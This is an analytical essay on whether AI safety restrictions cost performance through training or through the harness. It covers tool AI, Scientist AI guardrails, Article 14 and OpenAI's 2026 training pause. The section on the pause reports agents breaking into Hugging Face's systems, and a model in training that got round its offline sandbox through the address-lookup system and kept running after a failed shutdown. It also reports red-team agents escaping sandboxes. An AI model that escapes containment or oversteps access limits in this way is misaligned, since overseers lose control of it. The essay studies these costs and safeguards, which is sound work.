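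Varied training helps a model work in new harnesses, but the harness still affects its performance. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a model to keep skills that several modified versions of its harness had brought out. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, which it had not trained in, the model did better than models trained with rival methods but worse than it did in its original harness. A developer who trains a model under tight safety limits and later relaxes them should therefore expect some performance loss to remain until the model has trained under the relaxed limits.

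### How much the harness matters

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four general-purpose harnesses, and also tested Claude and GPT in their makers' own harnesses. The results for two of the models on 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks were as follows.

| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |

Moving from OpenHands to PI lowered Claude's score by 27 points and raised GPT's by 11, so the effect of the harness differed by 38 points between the two models. The models did not reliably do better with their makers' own harnesses. Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of three benchmarks, and Codex was never GPT's best.

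These harnesses differ in design, not in how strictly they limit the model, but some of the causes would also apply to safety limits. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 runs. Kimi K3 accounted for 48 of them because it kept sending an edit command without its content. In one of those runs, Kimi had worked out a design but written no code when OpenHands stopped it, and the same design passed in two other harnesses. PI has no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. Limits can therefore either help or hurt performance.

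Other studies find smaller effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran models repeatedly in the same harness to measure how much scores vary by chance. On its larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points, although the paper cites other work that found gaps of 23.8 and 27.4 points between the best and worst harness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 long AI research tasks in three harness settings, and the models' ranking never changed.

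Stronger models may depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses when the pass mark was 0.8 (correlation −0.73), but not when only full marks counted (+0.16). Better models may not eliminate architectural costs, particularly since even a highly skilled agent can't get through a network block.

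### When the losses add up

The alignment tax and the architectural cost can be added in percentage points when they affect different tasks. For example, training might make a model refuse some security work, while a missing network connection stops it installing packages for unrelated jobs. When both losses are small, the sum is nearly correct even if they overlap by chance. If each safeguard independently causes 2% of tasks to fail, the total is 3.96% rather than 4%.

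Large losses over long tasks can't simply be added together. In the earlier 50-step task, suppose a gate lowers the original model's success rate per step from 99% to 98%. If the gate and the training affect each step independently, together they lower it to about 96%.

| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.5% | 36.4% |
| Tuned model | 21.8% | 13.1% |

Training alone lowers the success rate by 38.7 points, and the gate alone lowers it by 24.1. These losses add up to 62.8 points, more than the original model's 60.5% success rate, but the actual combined loss is 47.4 points. Here the developer should multiply the remaining shares instead of adding the losses. Training leaves 36% of the original success rate and the gate leaves 60%, so both together leave about 22% of it, a success rate of 13.1%.

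Adding or multiplying the separate losses gives the wrong total when one safeguard changes the effect of the other. Suppose training leaves a model needing three or four attempts to write a valid command, which does little harm in a harness that allows many attempts. A harness that ends a run after three failed commands may also do little harm to the original model. Together they could end most runs, and the total loss would be far larger than the separate losses suggest. The total loss is smaller than they suggest when a restriction removes the situations where a trained weakness would matter, as when a harness stops after one step.

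A developer who uses better training to justify fewer approval gates should compare the complete old system with the complete new one. Adding the losses from the old gates to those from the new training would be a mistake, because no product has both. The developer should also list losses in different units separately, such as wrong answers and hours spent waiting for approval, unless somebody decides how many hours a wrong answer is worth.

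Finding out which of these cases applies requires testing all four systems, and one run of each is usually not enough to distinguish an interaction from chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agents on medical tasks, separates the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs of the same system.

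## Which cost do proposals to restrict autonomy impose?

People who want less autonomous AI mostly focus on danger, so they seldom say what kind of performance they would give up. A developer can work this out by checking whether a proposal changes the harness, the weights or both. Most proposals limit only what a system may do, so they impose an architectural cost. Scientist AI, a 2025 proposal, also changes how the developer trains the model, so it may impose an alignment tax too.

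### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea of tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

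Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post, gives the example of asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI might come up with one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases. A person who read a summary of both plans could reject the first.

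An agent and a tool do the same calculation, so turning an agent into a tool changes only the harness, and any loss in performance is an architectural cost. Karnofsky thought that programmers could make this change in most or all modern software, and that a very capable AI used as a tool could be "extraordinarily useful". He is clearly right about Google Maps, since someone has to drive the car anyway.

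A tool version of Codex would lose much more. Calculating and acting are still separate steps, as Karnofsky said, but the programmer would have to run each command and paste in the output.

Some people use "tool AI" for a stricter proposal. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, describes tools that learn only from fixed datasets and never by trying actions and observing the results. For example, a developer could train a model on chemical structures labelled by whether they became useful drugs, and doctors would then run trials on the candidates it picked. This version rules out reinforcement learning, so the model ends up with different weights. If the developer avoided reinforcement learning for safety, any ability the model lacks as a result is an alignment tax. Two proposals for tool AI may therefore impose different costs.

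### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a task such as translating a document or designing a machine part. He objects to picturing it as a single mind that pursues goals, and treats agents as one kind of product among many. One service could be to develop new services, so the collection might eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could.

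Drexler's idea is more a forecast than a call for restrictions. He later wrote, in a passage quoted in the forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, that he did not intend to disregard concerns about agents. But developers could adopt the idea as a safety measure, and the performance cost would then depend on how they built each service.

A developer could take a general model and give it one job, a few tools and a time limit. Loosening those limits would restore any lost performance, so the loss is architectural. The developer could instead train a small model for that one job. It would lack other abilities because it never learned them, and changing its settings would not add them. The missing abilities are an alignment tax if the developer trained the model narrowly to keep it from learning something dangerous. If the developer chose narrow training because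 it was cheap, they have nothing to do with safety.

Dividing work among services can also slow the work down, because something has to pass results from one service to the next. If a person does this, every handover adds a delay. If a program does it, most of the delay disappears, but the program and the services together may be as autonomous as the agent they were supposed to replace.

### Fully autonomous agents and Article 14

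Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, proposed a narrower limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control the model has over the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to call and, above that, whether the program continues. At the top level, it writes and runs new code without constraints that people have set in advance. They argue that the risk to people rises with each level and that developers should not build systems at the top level.

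This limit applies to the harness, so it imposes an architectural cost. Codex running in a sandbox would probably be acceptable, because people set the sandbox's limits in advance. Performance would suffer on jobs that need code to run beyond any such limit, perhaps including unattended repairs across a company's servers. Mitchell and colleagues weigh risks and benefits for values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, but they don't measure the performance lost at each level of autonomy, so their paper is evidence about risk but not about the size of the cost.

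Because the title uses the word "developed", the limit could also affect training. A developer who trains a coding model by reinforcement learning lets it run its own code thousands of times without anybody watching each run. The model can still practise this way if the limit allows it inside a sandbox. Otherwise, later models would have less experience to learn from, and the performance loss would be in their weights.

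Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to rank job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

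The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, oversight measures should be in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context.

Restricting a system's autonomy imposes an architectural cost, which could be close to zero or quite large. A stop button has no effect on performance until somebody presses it. A recruiter who checks every ranking slows the process and may make the results worse or better. If a company instead decides that its staff can't interpret a complicated model and replaces it with a simpler one, the loss comes from choosing a weaker model, not from safety training or a restriction on the original model.

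Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Measurements of the cost of compliance are therefore likely to be scarce for some time.

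### How Scientist AI would work

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to change the model as well as the system around it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the two main ways of training AI can both produce dangerous agents. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for reaching a goal, and people can't specify goals precisely enough to exclude every harmful way of reaching them. A system that learns by imitating people may pick up their tendencies to deceive and to preserve themselves. The paper's proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world without acting in it.

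It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with a probability. The paper explains this without equations, but the idea is standard in Bayesian statistics, where a theory gains weight when it predicts the data well. If *D* is the data and *T* a theory, then

*P*(*T* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *T*) *P*(*T*),

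where *P*(*T*) is how plausible the theory was beforehand. To find the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q*, the system averages over the theories:

*P*(*a* | *q*, *D*) = Σ<sub>T</sub> *P*(*a* | *q*, *T*) *P*(*T* | *D*).

No computer could list every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the result.

The developer of a Scientist AI would fix its training objective in advance and keep it independent of the system's interactions with the real world. An ordinary agent is rewarded when its actions have the right consequences, but a Scientist AI would not be rewarded for the consequences of its answers, so training would give it no incentive to influence events. MONA, the myopic method that Google DeepMind tested, also removes some incentives to influence events, but it still trains an agent.

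Bengio and colleagues add restrictions on how people use the system. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. A user could also ask for a prediction about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This matters for events like elections, where publishing a forecast can change the result.

### Two costs, and why it might still be useful

A Scientist AI may perform worse than an agent for two reasons. It might know less or reason less well because of its training, which would be an alignment tax. It also can't run a test or open a file to check an answer, which is an architectural cost. To separate these losses, a researcher would train one copy of a network as a Scientist AI and another by reinforcement learning, using the same data and compute for both, and test each with and without tools. This takes much more work than comparing a chatbot before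 and after refusal training, because the two copies' training differs from an early stage.

Someone could recover some of the performance lost to the architectural restriction by wrapping a Scientist AI in a loop. A program could query it for the command most likely to fix a failing test, run that command, and repeat. But the result would be an agent, so the safety argument for a system that doesn't act would no longer apply.

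Bengio and colleagues expect the system to remain useful mainly because science depends on understanding, and they think a system can have understanding without agency. They point out that a model of human behaviour doesn't have to behave like a human. They also argue that a system that predicts probabilities can help to design experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A would give a positive result 80% of the time under either theory, so its result wouldn't help to choose between them. Experiment B would give a positive result 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% under the second, so a positive result would raise the probability of the first theory from 50% to 90%. The system can calculate that B is the better experiment without running either, and a scientist can then run it.

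They also expect Scientist AI to improve with scale. Its training objective has a single best solution, and they argue that more compute brings the network closer to it, making the system both safer and more accurate. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception with more training. If they are right, the alignment tax would shrink as developers used more compute. But the argument shows only that a Scientist AI would get closer to the best solution for its own objective. It doesn't show that it would perform as well as an agent that had used the same compute to practise on real tasks, which is the comparison that matters to a company.

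LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to pursue this work, does not seem to have published such a comparison as of October 2026. The case for a small alignment tax is still theoretical.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio and colleagues allow that some people may keep using agents. For that case, they propose that a Scientist AI could check each action before an agent takes it, estimate the probability of various harms, and block the action if the risk is above a limit that people have set.

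Averaging over theories makes such a guardrail cautious. Suppose it gives 90% weight to a theory on which an action has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, and 10% weight to a theory on which the chance is 40%. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.1%. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the action, while a system that relied only on the likelier theory would allow it. The drawback is that the blocked action was probably harmless. If a company set the limit at 5%, the guardrail would allow the action.

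A Scientist AI used as a guardrail gates the agent's actions, so any performance the agent loses is an architectural cost. Weaknesses from the guardrail's own training matter only if they lead to worse decisions about which actions to allow. A Scientist AI may therefore impose both architectural and training costs when a scientist uses it in place of an agent, but only the architectural cost when a company uses it to supervise one.

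Bengio and colleagues also mention simpler ways to make agents safer. A developer could train a model on only one subject, which may cause an alignment tax, or reduce the range of actions it can take, which has an architectural cost. They also suggest limiting how far ahead an agent can plan. Which type of cost this has depends on whether the developer limits planning through the harness or, as in MONA, through training.

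### Why Gwern expects tools to become agents

Gwern argues that tool AI is unstable because people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. The argument's two premises, that agents perform better in use and that they learn better, concern different costs.

The premise about use depends partly on speed. Under Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer causes half of the delay, so speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

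People also make mistakes. In advanced chess, where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly winning because their opponents had made a human error, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. Customers also usually want the finished job, not just advice on how to do it.

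These examples compare a program that acts alone with one that must work through a person. Both can use the same model weights, so the loss is an architectural cost. Its size varies widely. One hour of human review in a week-long laboratory experiment slows the work by less than 1%, while in debugging, waiting a minute for approval after every minute of computing doubles the time. Bengio and colleagues chose a field in which this premise is comparatively weak.

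The premise about learning is that a system can learn more if it chooses what to do. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, reached positions that weren't in those records, and went from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern also imagines training a robot arm to grip an object from recordings of random movements. Almost none of the recordings would contain a successful grip, so the model would have almost nothing to learn from, while an agent could keep improving on its best attempt so far. Data from human experts has a similar gap, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and the data therefore doesn't show what happens after one.

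Abilities gained in this way are in the weights, so if a developer gives up reinforcement learning for safety, the missing ability is an alignment tax. But this premise doesn't count against a proposal that restricts only the finished product. A company could train a Go program by self-play and then sell a version that only recommends moves. Karnofsky's original proposal, Mitchell and colleagues' limit and Article 14 all seem to allow this, unless the restrictions also deprive the developer of the records it needs to train later models.

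Gwern also defines an action very broadly. The definition includes attention, the mechanism that lets a neural network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, and the automatic search for good training settings. Every current large language model uses attention, and no proposal discussed here would forbid it. A Scientist AI could use both attention and the automatic search. Other examples, such as looking something up in a database, can happen after training, and a harness that prevents them imposes an architectural cost.

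### Replies to Gwern

Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer, in which case it is a tool. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Real agents often haven't learned this. Sohail and Haider's unrestricted assistant, for example, guessed which client the user meant when it could have asked.

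Some critics accept that agents are useful but doubt that agency makes them intelligent. They argue that most of a model's ability comes from predicting enormous amounts of fixed data, and that training it to act as an agent adds fairly little. If so, avoiding reinforcement learning would impose only a small alignment tax. This argument has weakened as more of the gains have come from post-training, though it may still hold for subjects such as history, where no program can check an answer.

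Another reply is that a system can be restricted without a person in the loop. High-frequency trading programs act on their own, but their owners limit what they can do. Amdahl's law shows that waiting for human approval can slow a system considerably, but this doesn't apply to a fixed limit that a computer enforces in a fraction of a second. Such a limit may still rule out some profitable trades.

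Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. A law that applied to every competitor would also weaken the argument about competition, since no company could gain customers by dropping the restriction. Companies would still face competition from countries without the law. The law also wouldn't make the restricted systems any more capable, so the architectural cost would remain.

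*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whatever the developers intend. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. If the supplement is right, preventing a model from acting doesn't make it a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it may still have something like goals when it writes its summary. A developer would accept the architectural cost and get less safety than expected. Bengio and colleagues share this concern, so they want to change the training too.

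### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A single safety measure can restrict both the use and the training of a model, as a decision by OpenAI shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer and by tightening security and monitoring. The new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is an architectural cost because it comes from software that monitors the model. OpenAI also wrote that the higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

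Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that these changes were not enough. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses could reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began a review three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

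OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a model, so pausing inference with tools prevented OpenAI from using those models as agents. Because the pause didn't change the models' weights, any work that staff couldn't do in the meantime was an architectural cost. The restriction seems to have applied only inside OpenAI, since the company later spoke of resuming "internal inference", and Exame notes that customers use a different environment.

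Pausing training, by contrast, delayed the next improvement, a delay that Leike would call a time-to-deployment tax. It imposed no alignment tax, because the models did not get worse and OpenAI gave them no safety training. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped, so it gave up any improvement that further training might have produced.

OpenAI restarted training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from sandboxes, and OpenAI made repairs. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed that the new defences work. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research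 had found other weaknesses in an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had not verified the fixes for those either, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI resumed training its frontier models after the pause, but still without internet access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, it will keep this restriction until it believes its safeguards are adequate. The models can practise on stored web pages, but those pages don't change, and an agent can't complete a purchase on them. If a model trained this way later does worse on the live web than one that had practised there, the lost performance will be an alignment tax, because the difference will be in the weights. OpenAI could reduce the loss by building realistic imitations of websites. No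 one has published an estimate of how large the loss is.

OpenAI said that its training reward had already correctly penalised the behaviour, but the model did it anyway. This is a reason not to rely on training alone. The network filter also failed, so the incident isn't evidence that restrictions work better than training.

### The evidence each side would need

The table shows which cost follows from each proposal.

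| Proposal | What it restricts | What changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Carrying out actions | Harness | Architectural |
| Tool AI without reinforcement learning | Carrying out actions and learning from them | Both | Both |
| Drexler's services, using a general model | Task, tools and time | Harness | Architectural |
| Drexler's services, using models trained narrowly for safety | What each model learns | Both | Both |
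| Limit on fully autonomous agents | Running code without preset constraints | Harness | Architectural |
| Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can't oversee | Mostly harness | Architectural |
| Scientist AI used by researchers | Acting, and the training objective | Both | Both |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | An agent's risky actions | Harness | Architectural |
| OpenAI's pause | Tool use and training | Harness; weights stay as they are | Architectural, plus delay |
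| OpenAI's training without internet access | Practice on the live web | Training harness, and so the weights | Alignment tax, if the loss persists |

When a proposal restricts only the harness, both sides need tests of the same model with and without the restriction. Evidence about RLHF or refusal training isn't relevant. For Article 14, they would need to know how long overseers take and how often they catch a real mistake.

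If a proposal changes the training objective, the evidence has to come from comparing two models trained with the same data and compute. To support the claim that agents learn better, Gwern's side would need to show that a model trained by reinforcement learning still performs better when neither model can use tools. If it performed better only when both had tools, that would show it had learned to act better, but not whether it understood more. Bengio's side would need a Scientist AI that matches the model trained by reinforcement learning at forecasting or at choosing experiments, on problems whose answers neither model could have seen.

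Using a Scientist AI as a guardrail needs a different test. Researchers would put the same agent behind a Scientist AI and behind an ordinary classifier that uses as much compute, set both to stop the same share of harmful actions, and count how many harmless actions each blocked. If the Scientist AI blocked fewer, that would be good evidence for Bengio's approach, even if a Scientist AI turned out to be a poor substitute for an agent.

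A developer could measure the effect of training without the internet by training two copies of a smaller, less dangerous model, one on stored pages and the other on the live web under close supervision. It would then give both copies the same tasks on the live web. A frontier company that believes its containment is inadequate can't safely do the live-web training with its best model, so it would have to extrapolate from weaker ones.
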